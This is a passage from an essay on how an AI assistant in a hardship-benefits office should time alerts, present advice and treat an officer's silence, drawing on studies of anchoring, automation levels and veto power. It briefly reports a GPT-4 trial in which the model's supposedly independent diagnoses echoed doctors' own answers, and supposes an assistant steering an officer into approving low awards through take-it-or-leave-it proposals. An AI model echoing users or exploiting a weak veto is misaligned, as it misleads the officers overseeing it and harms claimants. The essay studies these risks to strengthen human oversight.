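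The researchers then asked 15 models to place the same messages. When the models could see the whole conversation, they chose a point that some participant had called ideal in 57.8% of cases. When they had to decide live, turn by turn, this fell to 19.0%. In the live task, they spoke before anyone's acceptable range had begun in 46.4% of cases and after everyone's had ended in only 1.0%. Outsiders doing the live task did somewhat better, with 23.7% ideal and 39.7% too early, so part of the difficulty is not knowing where a conversation will go.

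The models' written reasoning suggests another part. In 92.8% of the justifications for speaking, the model argued that the message was relevant to the current point. It explicitly weighed waiting in 0.14%. A benefits assistant with the same habit would raise a possible fraud as soon as it found one, perhaps while the officer was still reading why the claimant needed help. (Whether she should form her own view before seeing such advice is a separate matter.)

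Training an assistant to wait, based on evidence from casual chats, could make it less intrusive but its worst errors more frequent. In a chat about a holiday, a premature message is a nuisance and a late one is merely useless, but in a hardship office, a late eviction file can lead to someone losing their home.

### Rationing questions

Assistants also interrupt to ask for information. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested a cap on such questions, which they call an interruption budget, with eight models and simulated users in customer service. They counted each question as one unit of attention, then added up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the assistant could have looked up the answer.

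Limiting agents to one to three questions per task reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. Having the agent check a memory of earlier answers before asking each question reduced the demand by another 13%. This tradeoff looks good for shopping. But an agent that has reached its limit carries on without the answer, and in a hardship claim it could have to guess whether a deposit from the claimant's sister was a gift or wages. Losing 6–14% of the reward would be hard to justify if it meant more wrongly refused claims.

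The design doesn't count required confirmations and identity checks towards the budget, so an agent can never skip one to save the user's attention. This is worth copying, and the office could treat urgent claims the same way.

### Using the time while an agent works

An interruption is less disruptive when the person is already waiting for the assistant. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied waits of about a minute while an agent built a web tool or generated a video. Their system, Sidecar, put a second chat beside the main agent's chat. It listed choices the agent had made that the user had never specified, and suggested directions to explore. It held back new suggestions while the user was typing to the main agent.

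Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried the tasks with and without Sidecar. They spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Their median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but their rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Six noticed unwanted choices while the agent was still working. The sessions were short and the tool was new to everyone, so the effect may fade.

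For the benefits officer, the equivalent would be a one-line note, while the assistant was still assembling the file, that it had counted the sister's deposit as income. She could correct the error before it reached the summary and the draft. The rise in mental demand is a reason not to fill every pause this way, particularly for someone who decides claims all day.

### Assistants with their own schedule

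An assistant that runs in the background also decides when to contact the user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants on phones, speakers and watches and in cars that increasingly bring up reminders and start conversations themselves. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that runs on augmented-reality glasses and a phone. It keeps sensors such as location and motion on all the time, uses the camera more sparingly, and might offer the next bus time as the wearer approaches a stop. In a trial with 20 people, 85% were satisfied and willing to use it daily. When the researchers adapted existing models to the same job, the models offered needless help and missed moments when help was needed.

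If the benefits assistant works on new claims overnight and delivers a briefing at nine, the officer is spared a morning of alerts. This is probably the best arrangement for most claims, but it makes omissions harder to notice than delays. The officer can see when a late alert arrived, but a claim missing from the briefing looks to her like one nobody has made.

### What the officer has to keep

The office can safely automate most timing if it keeps some control over the exceptions. The most important safeguard is a set of never-delay categories, which are kinds of case that go to the officer at once, whatever the assistant estimates. People should define these by facts that ordinary software can check, such as an eviction date within five working days, or no heating in a home with a small child. On the figures above, a category justifies interrupting the officer if more than 2% of its files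 are truly urgent. It also has to stay fairly narrow, because if half the files qualify, she will get alerts all day and start dismissing them unread.

She also needs to see a queue of every claim the office has received, including those the assistant is still preparing, with each claim's arrival time, any deadline and the reason for its position. She should be able to sort the queue by arrival time and open any file. The office should also set a maximum holding time, because if the assistant always puts the most urgent file first, new claims can keep a low-ranked one waiting indefinitely.

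Users' ability to change the schedule also matters. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 writers set the conditions for AI helpers to step in. Each writer chose a trigger, such as a pause or a finished sentence, and described when help would be useful, for example when a claim lacked evidence. The description was necessary because a pause can mean that a writer is stuck, concentrating or rereading. Over a week, the writers used these settings to plan for difficulties they expected, but they still often ignored suggestions so that they could keep their flow.

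The officer could similarly ask to receive ordinary files only between decisions, and nothing before ten. Xuan and colleagues usefully separate such scheduling preferences from preferences about autonomy, such as "Always ask before purchases over $50", so that changing when the assistant contacts her doesn't change what it may do without asking her. But she should not be able to switch off the never-delay categories, because the claimant would bear the consequences.

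Finally, the office needs a record of when each file was ready, when the officer first saw it and why the assistant held it. A decision letter looks the same whether the file waited ten minutes or four days. Only a comparison across many files would show, say, that claims in poor English wait longer than others, much as only a comparison of many summaries revealed the gender bias in care records. (What happens to an action when she doesn't answer a request in time needs its own rule.)

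### Does estimating urgency already judge the case?

One could object that the assistant is still deciding more than timing. To estimate a 5% chance that a claim is urgent, it must read the file and judge how badly the claimant needs the money, which is close to the question that the rules reserve for the officer. If it ranks a claim last, it has in effect judged the hardship to be mild.

The objection seems right for claims where delay changes the outcome. If the eviction happens on Monday and the officer first sees the file on Tuesday, granting the claim will help very little. The objection is much weaker for the broken cooker, where a wrong ranking makes the claimant wait some hours longer and the officer still decides everything that matters. Handling claims strictly in order of arrival would avoid any judgement of need, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the family facing eviction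 would have to wait behind every claim for a cooker that broke on Thursday.

Fixed categories limit the problem because people decide in advance which facts make a case urgent, and the software only checks whether those facts are present. The assistant then uses its own estimate to order the remaining files, within the maximum holding time. But if the fact that makes a claim urgent is in a consultant's letter that the assistant never opened, the software finds no match and the claim waits its turn. The office can reduce this risk by asking every claimant on the form whether they will lose their home, heating or food by a particular date, and sending any claim with a near date straight to the officer.

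## Advice before or after a person's own view, and the time left to decide

Even when a file reaches the benefits officer at a good moment, the assistant's recommendation can push her towards an answer if it is the first thing she reads. The office could order the work in three ways. With advice first, she sees the recommendation together with the claim. With judgement first, she records a provisional decision from the documents, then sees the recommendation and can change her mind. With advice on request, she sees the recommendation only if she clicks for it.

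The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure or answer to pull later judgements towards it. The usual explanation is that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it with effort, and may stop too soon. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) apply this explanation to AI advice in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Suppose the assistant recommends £400 for a heating debt but the bills support only £250. An officer who starts from £400 might adjust down to £320 and stop there.

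If she judges first, she anchors on her own figure instead. This protects her if the £400 is wrong. But if she has overlooked a second bill and £400 is right, she may move only from £250 to £300. With advice on request, she will usually have looked at the claim before she clicks, but she won't have committed to an answer. She is most likely to click when she feels unsure.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested 312 people, who saw an anchor either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. The score was the distance between the estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so 0 means someone repeated the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards.

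AI advice can anchor a person's judgment very strongly. In the mammogram experiment that EDPS cites, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

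### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some conditions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's suggestion.

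When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% under the forcing designs, and 49% with no AI. Across all meals, though, the forcing designs brought no gain (57% against 56%), which suggests that people lost about as much on the good suggestions as they gained on the bad ones. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong suggestions. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement works better than a 30-second wait.

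In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the findings an AI had flagged along with the image, and eight recorded their own reading before seeing the flags. The first group marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, and the second group marked 65%.

The AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should have looked much alike, so comparing them helps isolate the flag's effect. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. A fraud flag with a threshold could affect the benefits officer in the same way, leading her to read two similar claims very differently.

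Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists, but they made little use of the AI afterwards. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Compared with radiologists who saw the advice first, they rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The AI alone was more accurate (94%) than either group (91% with advice first and 90% with judgement first), so they were often wrong to disregard its advice.

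### What studies with language models add

The meal and X-ray tasks called for a short answer. A language model's advice also comes with fluent reasons, which might make bad advice harder to resist. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, Yan revised them, and half were misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random.

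| | Advice misleading | Advice sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | 53.5% correct | 65.2% correct |
| Advice first | 37.3% correct | 66.2% correct |

Judging first protects strongly against misleading advice, and the small loss on sound advice could be chance. How much it helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. If *x* is the share of misleading recommendations, judging first gains 16.2*x* percentage points of accuracy and loses 1.0(1 − *x*), so it raises overall accuracy when *x* is above about 6%. If 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong, the order makes almost no difference to the total number of correct decisions. This estimate is very rough, because Yan's data would also fit no loss on sound advice, or a loss of around 12 points, which would raise the break-even share above 40%.

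Doctors working with a stronger adviser did at least as well when the advice came first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own assessment of written cases. Doctors scored 85% with advice first and 82% with their own judgement first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75% using conventional resources. But the advice-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored close to 90%, so doctors who anchored on its answer were usually anchoring on a good one.

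In the trial, the model also often repeated the doctors' own answers, a problem that earlier systems didn't have. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering them. Yet its "independent" list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model saw only the case. An officer who types "refuse, savings too high" and then asks for the assistant's view may likewise get her own view back. The office should therefore have the assistant finish and store its recommendation before it receives hers.

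People can reject good advice even when it is independent. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had doctors diagnose difficult kidney cases, then showed them GPT-5's suggestion. The share of answers that included the right diagnosis rose from 25.4% to 57.5%. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, though the 69 seem to include many cases where the AI was also right. But when the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor switched in only 85 of 178 cases. The trial had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how many of the other 93 errors a different order would have prevented.

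A separate group of doctors without AI got 37.2% right, well above the 25.4% the AI group got before seeing any advice. One possible explanation is that people put less effort into a provisional answer when they know help is coming. If so, an officer who must enter a view before she can continue may enter the first thing that comes to mind.

Two results count against a general rule of judging first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than under a "sequential hand-off". The psychiatric result is more troubling, because assessing someone's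 risk of violence is closer to casework than replacing an ingredient is. The meta-analysis is less direct evidence, because the clinician doesn't necessarily judge first in a sequential hand-off.

### Advice on request, or only on disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. When AI advice was available on request, people asked for it in 26.5% of trials and followed it more often than advice that appeared automatically. They avoided some of the AI's errors by not asking, but also missed correct advice they needed, and their overall accuracy didn't change.

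Another of their experiments hid the AI's answer unless it contradicted the person's own. People reached 93.2% accuracy, slightly above the AI's 92.5% but not significantly better than when they saw the advice from the start. This design saves effort, since nobody reads advice that agrees with them. But when the person and the AI make the same mistake, nothing appears on the screen. If the officer and her assistant both overlook the consultant's letter, the refusal goes out without another check.

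### Which claims deserve a first judgement

The evidence supports having the officer judge before she sees the advice when she can reach a competent view from the documents, the advice is wrong fairly often or its errors are serious, and she has time to do both steps properly. Suspected fraud and refusals that depend on whether someone's circumstances amount to hardship fit these conditions well. Judging first is a poor use of her time when an entitlement follows from fixed rules, where the assistant may be better at the arithmetic. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises work with 227 radiologists who gave AI advice too little weight. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, which is a reason to show the officer the advice early when she is unfamiliar with a rule.

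Fogliato and colleagues found that whether veterinary radiologists saw the AI's advice before or after forming their own view made little difference for findings critical to the animal's health, probably because the radiologists already examined those carefully. High stakes alone are therefore a weaker reason to choose one order over the other than they appear.

Everett and colleagues at first found no significant difference in time between the two orders, but when they excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, judging first took 92 seconds longer per case. Judging first is also practical for large batches. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label texts in several languages, people worked through batches of more than 10,000 items and saw the model's labels only after choosing their own. The model's labels then revealed some examples that people had missed.

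Judging first may also matter to the people affected by the decision. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to doctors using diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed a view before looking at the AI's output. This doesn't show that the diagnosis was better, but it is relevant to accountability. If a claimant asks how the decision was reached, the officer can give a more convincing answer if she formed her own view before seeing the recommendation.

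For the officer's first judgement to be her own, the office has to hide the draft letter and the fraud flag as well as the recommendation, because they also reveal the assistant's answer. She needs the original documents, at least for claims of the kinds above, because a one-page summary may have left out the evidence against that answer. Her provisional view can be short, perhaps one of the four lawful outcomes and the main reason for it.

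### Ten days or ten minutes

All of this takes time, and the assistant's schedule determines how much the officer has. The decision window runs from when a file reaches her to its deadline. Suppose the law requires a decision by noon on the 20th on the claim from the woman with the lung condition, and the file doesn't yet contain the letter from the woman's consultant.

If the file arrives ten days earlier, the officer can read every document, notice that the claimant mentions a hospital, and ask for the letter. She can phone the claimant, discuss the case with a colleague, leave it overnight, or take it to her manager while the manager still has time to think. She can also reject the draft letter and write a different one.

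If the same file arrives at ten to twelve, she has the same formal powers, but in practice she can only read the summary, open one or two documents and perhaps reach the claimant by phone. The letter won't arrive by noon. She can take the case to her manager, who will have about eight minutes to consider it, or ask for an extension if the law allows one. If it doesn't, "your evidence was incomplete" becomes a tempting ground for refusal, because it needs no further enquiry and the assistant may already have drafted it.

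A claims reviewer can have many days before a deadline but little time for each file. If 300 files arrive together ten working days before their deadlines, and she spends six hours a day on them, she has 12 minutes for each. The ten days do at least let her request missing letters from the hospital on the first morning and decide other claims while she waits. The office therefore has to consider both the days before the deadline and the hours she can spend on the files.

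### What time pressure does to reliance on advice

Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles, with or without timers on the screen. The AI's advice was sometimes wrong or second-best. Without timers, it made no significant difference to how often people accepted such advice whether they saw it before or after making their own judgement. With timers, people who saw the advice first worked faster and accepted more of it than people who judged first, although overall accuracy was similar. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the habits people formed under time pressure continued after the timers were removed. An officer who spends the morning clearing late files may treat the afternoon's files as if they were late too.

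Other studies mostly suggest the same. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance on AI advice in a pathology task was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people worse at telling when to follow advice and slightly lowered their accuracy. In *PaperTrail* (2026), users of a research tool had about twenty minutes per session and often blamed the time limit for how little they checked. These effects are modest, and the last is self-reported.

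Time pressure is still a problem when people judge before seeing advice, because rushed first judgements are worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and always asked for their own answer before revealing the machine's. People changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after two seconds' viewing and 14.8% after ten. They did not accept significantly more of the machine's errors under time pressure, but each person saw only two errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out an effect.

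The most useful experiment for the benefits office varied both when people could use a language model and how long they had to decide. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some of them unreliable or conflicting, and asked them to make a reasoned decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use the model at the start, throughout, only near the end, or never.

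People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes helped people who began alone a great deal and the others very little. People's ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between the groups, so the officer probably wouldn't notice the effect in herself.

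When a file arrives at ten to twelve, opening the assistant's page first is probably the best she can do, but doing the same with ten days left could waste most of the benefit of the extra time. The office would do better to withhold the recommendation on early files than to require a provisional judgement on late ones, because she has no time to form one worth recording on a late file.

### "It only controls when files arrive"

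A manager might defend the assistant's schedule by arguing that a file's arrival time can't influence the officer's decision, because she decides on the evidence and gets the same file, with the same evidence and the same four options, whenever it arrives.

The argument fails because the same file can give her different evidence and options depending on when it arrives. At ten to twelve she can't get the consultant's letter, which she could have got a week earlier. She may also use the evidence she has differently, as participants in Zhi and colleagues' study did when everyone had the same documents and only the time and the access to the model varied.

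The pressure on her comes from the assistant as well as the legal deadline. The law gave the office the whole period, and the assistant used most of it before she saw the file. This can happen even if the assistant is unbiased. If complicated claims take longest to assemble, and the assistant delivers each file when the page is finished, she gets the least time for the claims that need the most thought, which are also the ones where its draft is most likely to be wrong.

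The manager's defence holds for claims she would decide the same way in ten minutes or ten days, which probably include many routine ones. To find out how many, the office could choose some files at random for early preparation and compare how often she changes the draft on those and on the rest. Without random selection, comparing early and late files would mislead, because the late ones are harder to begin with.

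A minimum window for her decision would limit the assistant's influence without any such test. The office could require every claim to reach her at least five working days before its deadline, even if the assistant has not finished with it. Claims with shorter deadlines would go to her on arrival. An unfinished file with a list of what is missing is more useful to her than a polished one delivered just before the deadline, because she still has time to send for the missing letter.

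## Final approval, veto and what silence means

Even when a file reaches the officer five working days before its deadline, she might not answer it, perhaps because she is ill or busy with other claims. If the assistant has a letter ready to send, whether it goes out depends on which power the office's rules give her over it.

Final approval means nothing happens until a person says yes. A veto lets a person stop a proposed action, and under a veto-only rule the action proceeds unless she says no. The power to amend lets her change a proposal before it takes effect, for example by raising an award from £40 a week to £100. The power to reverse lets her undo an action the assistant has already taken.

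| Power | Officer at her desk | Officer away |
|---|---|---|
| Final approval | She says yes or no | The letter waits |
| Veto | She can stop the letter within a set time | The letter goes out |
| Amendment | She can send a different letter | Nobody changes the letter |
| Reversal | She can undo a decision that has gone out | The decision stands, and may do its damage before she returns |

Approval and veto give her almost the same power while she is at her desk, and the difference only matters when she doesn't answer. Amendment determines what she can send, so the office also needs one of the other rules to settle what her silence means.

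An officer who reads a letter and deliberately lets the veto period run out seems to have decided in much the same sense as one who clicks yes. But her entry in the software's log looks the same as that of a colleague who was away and never read the letter. Under a veto-only rule, some letters will go out that no person has decided on, although the hardship rules allow only a person to grant or refuse a claim.

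### Ten levels of automation

The ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied to each stage of work goes back to a report on remotely operated underwater robots, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In its usual condensed form, it runs as follows:

| Level | What the computer does | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
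| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| **5** | **Carries out its suggestion if the person approves** | **Nothing happens** |
| **6** | **Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts** | **The computer acts** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The computer acts |
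| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer acts |

Silence means no under final approval (level 5) and yes under a veto-only rule (level 6). Above level 6, the officer can reverse a decision only if she knows about it. She is always told at level 7, but at level 9 she can reverse only the decisions that the assistant chooses to report.

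The condensed scale also weakened the original's time requirement at level 6. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces part of the three-page table from 1978, in which the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed version gives the person only "a restricted time to veto". An office could satisfy that wording with a 30-second countdown, which would clearly fail the original.

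Johnson and colleagues have several objections to the scale itself. Its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but designers later applied it to whole systems. A hardship claim has many steps, and the benefits assistant works at different levels on different steps. It may search the files at level 10, with nobody reviewing what it left unopened, and send the letter at level 5. The order of the levels is also doubtful. A computer that offers options ranks low on the scale, but it may hold more power than its level suggests if it can filter the options and the person has no other way to learn about them. For example, the assistant may list payment and refusal but omit a loan.

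Shneiderman (2020) proposes replacing the single scale with two, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control the person has, and aiming high on both. Two scales fit the benefits office better because the assistant does the same amount of work whether its letters need approval or go out after two hours. The choice between these rules changes only the officer's control.

### Consent and exception

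Aviation researchers call the two rules management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, which corresponds to level 5, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start an action by itself, and the pilot steps in if something is wrong. This corresponds to level 6 or higher, depending on whether the pilot is told of the action beforehand.

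*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, 78.2% of whom had at some point been surprised by their automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, where the automation acts only after they approve, and their most common reason was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, where the automation acts unless they veto it, when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Giving up consent is harder to defend under pressure than on minor tasks, because a busy pilot is also less likely to notice an action that needs a veto. But waiting for consent in an aircraft can itself be dangerous, so the pilots' preference may still have been reasonable.

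Requiring consent also has a weakness, because people agree to things they have not understood. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the action proceed. They were worst at noticing that the automation was carrying out the instruction wrongly, especially when it did more than they expected.

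In the benefits office, this could happen if a letter granting help with heating also closed the claimant's separate application for help with rent. An officer who checks the heating award and clicks yes has closed the rent application too, without knowing it. Final approval protects the claimant when the officer is absent, but does much less when she is present and has no reason to look for the second action. (How often people approve what an AI proposes, and whether approving it amounts to judging it, needs evidence of its own.)

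### Why a veto is weaker than a decision

Suppose the officer thinks a claimant should get £100 a week. The assistant can make one proposal, and if the officer rejects it, the claimant gets nothing. The assistant proposes £40. She thinks this is much too low but better than nothing, so she lets it through. If she could amend the proposal, the claimant would get £100.

This is a small version of the agenda-setter model, which Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* to explain public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets and the official cannot change. If the fallback is bad enough, voters will accept a budget well above the one they want, so the official can use the threat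 of closed schools to get it.

Let *x* be the assistant's proposal and *r* the weekly payment if the officer rejects it. If she minds an error equally in either direction, she accepts whenever the proposal is at least as close to £100 as the fallback is:

|*x* − 100| ≤ |*r* − 100|

If the fallback is £0, she prefers anything between £0 and £200 to a refusal. An assistant built to save money could therefore get her to approve £5 a week, and one built to please claimants could get her to approve £195. A better fallback strengthens her veto. If it is £60, perhaps because the office pays a standard interim award whenever she rejects a proposal, she accepts only £60 to £140, and the £40 proposal fails.

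Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters can be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse". The schools then stay open after a no vote, so the threat of closing them no longer works. They show the same effect with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve.

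Oregon later provided a test when it changed what school districts could spend if voters rejected a budget. Before 1987, this fallback was often zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept it at the previous year's spending or higher. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

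The model rests on assumptions that a benefits office may not meet. It assumes a single vote, with no second proposal. Each voter knows the one amount they most prefer and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The official knows these preferences and wants to spend as much as possible. Romer and Rosenthal wrote about referendums, so applying their model to an AI assistant is an inference.

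The range of proposals the officer will accept depends only on her preferences and the fallback, so the assistant need not know those preferences or want anything. If it proposes £40 because it misread a payslip, £40 is still within that range. The assistant's knowledge and motives do affect which proposal it makes.

The assumption of a single proposal matters much more. If the officer can reject £40 and get a new proposal a minute later, she can keep rejecting proposals until one comes close to £100, which makes her veto almost as useful as the power to amend. If the file arrives just before the deadline, she may have time for only one proposal. The model therefore fits late files best, which is another reason to send files early.

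The assumption that she already knows the right amount makes the model too optimistic. If her idea of the claimant's needs comes from the assistant's summary, £40 may look right to her, and she won't feel that she is settling.

All of this applies to approval as well as veto, because an officer whose approval is needed for every letter, but who can only say yes or no, is in the same position as one with a veto. She can choose the amount herself only if she has the power to amend the letter. To use that power, she needs a letter she can edit and an assistant that doesn't treat her change as an error to correct.

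### Four ways to treat silence

The default on silence is what the system does if the person does not answer in time. It can proceed with the action, hold it until she answers, cancel it, or pass it to another person.

Two programming tools treat a user's silence in opposite ways. Jules, Google's coding agent, presents a plan before it writes any code, and the user can approve it or ask for changes. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan itself on a timer, so there is "no need to babysit". In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent has to ask before it switches to another mode, such as planning. According to an explanation in *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, these requests expire after 15 seconds. If that happens while the user is in another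 window, the software tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, although nobody clicked "Reject".

Jules's default is easier to defend because the agent works on a copy of the project and the user can discard the result. As a further safeguard, Google has since added a second agent that criticises and refines every plan that doesn't need human intervention. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. Such a critic can catch errors, but a claimant cannot hold it responsible for a refusal.

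Cursor's default causes a different problem by treating a missing answer as a no, so the agent acts on an instruction the user never gave. In a benefits office, this could put "officer rejected the award" on a claimant's record when the officer was at lunch and hadn't answered. The office should record "no answer" separately from "yes" and "no", whatever the system does next.

| Default | Where it fits | Example | Main risk |
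|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Reversible actions that someone checks later | Asking a claimant for a missing payslip | Nobody does the later check |
| Hold | Irreversible actions that can wait | Refusing a claim | The deadline passes |
| Cancel | Actions that go wrong with age | A payment calculated from last week's bank balance | The request disappears while the need remains |
| Pass to another person | Time-critical actions that are hard to undo | A rent payment to prevent an eviction | The other person is away too, or knows less about the case |

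If the system cancels an action, it should cancel only that action and return the claim to the queue. Otherwise the claimant loses her case because an officer missed a message.

The choice between proceeding and holding depends on how much harm a wrong action does compared with a late one. Suppose 100 letters fall due while the officer is away and, as in the earlier illustration, 5 are wrong. If the system proceeds, all 5 go out. If it holds the letters and she stops 1 of the 5 on her return, holding has prevented one wrong letter and delayed 95 good ones. On those figures, it is worthwhile only if a wrong letter does more than 95 times the harm of a late one. If she would catch all 5, the ratio falls to 19. (Her mistaken changes to good letters would make holding look worse.)

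A wrong refusal that costs someone their home could easily do 95 times as much harm as a day's delay to a cooker grant, but a needless request for a payslip could not. The default should therefore vary by type of action, even within one claim. The case for holding an action until someone checks it is weaker if the check rarely finds errors. Accountability can still justify holding a refusal when the comparison of harms doesn't, because nobody can explain the reasons for a letter that was sent when a timer ran out.

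A veto period also needs a rule about when it starts. If the office gives the officer two hours to stop a letter and the assistant sends it to her at half past four on a Friday, it goes out that evening while she is on the train. Her veto existed the whole time. Under a default of proceeding, an assistant that controls timing can therefore control outcomes as well, with no intention to do so. The office can prevent this by counting only the hours when the officer is at work and has access to the file. (Some offices may want such time limits in a form that software can enforce, which is a matter of how to write the rules down.)

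### When holding does the harm

Holding a case until the responsible person returns can have irreversible consequences, even though it is the natural choice for a decision that only a person may make. For example, a tenant faces eviction on Monday. Her file is ready on Friday morning, but the officer is ill and the last payment run is at four that afternoon. If the system holds the file, the outcome is the same as a refusal, except that she receives no reasons and so has nothing to appeal against. If the system proceeds, the assistant grants a claim that the rules say only a person may decide.

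Passing the file on is the best answer, provided it happens early enough. Suppose a decision is needed by four o'clock and the office gives each person two hours. If the assistant sends the file to the officer at ten, it goes to her deputy at noon and the manager at two. If the assistant sends it at one instead, the deputy gets one hour and the manager gets none. The time limits have to fit between the file's arrival and the last moment when an answer would still help, so a longer chain needs an earlier start. If the officer has already marked herself as ill, the system should send the file straight to her deputy.

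Someone also has to decide what happens if all three stay silent. The office could adopt a rule to pay the landlord one week's rent when the claimant has a documented eviction date, nobody has answered and the last payment run is about to close. Ordinary software can check those facts, and the officer would still decide the full claim on her return. Like the interim award in the agenda-setter example, this payment would give the claimant some help even though nobody had acted.

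This is still a compromise, because the people who wrote the rule authorised payments of this kind but nobody judged this tenant's circumstances. Some of the money will go to people who don't qualify. That is probably acceptable for a week's rent if it prevents evictions, but it would be a poor argument for letting the system grant whole claims in the same way. The office should also review each use of the rule on the next working day, because an assistant that often delivers urgent files late on Fridays would make the exception routine.

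### A veto that costs too much to use

A veto can give an officer no real control even when she is present, has plenty of time and knows the proposal is wrong. One reason is that the alternative may be worse, as when turning down £40 leaves the claimant with nothing. Another is that refusing may have bad consequences for the officer herself.

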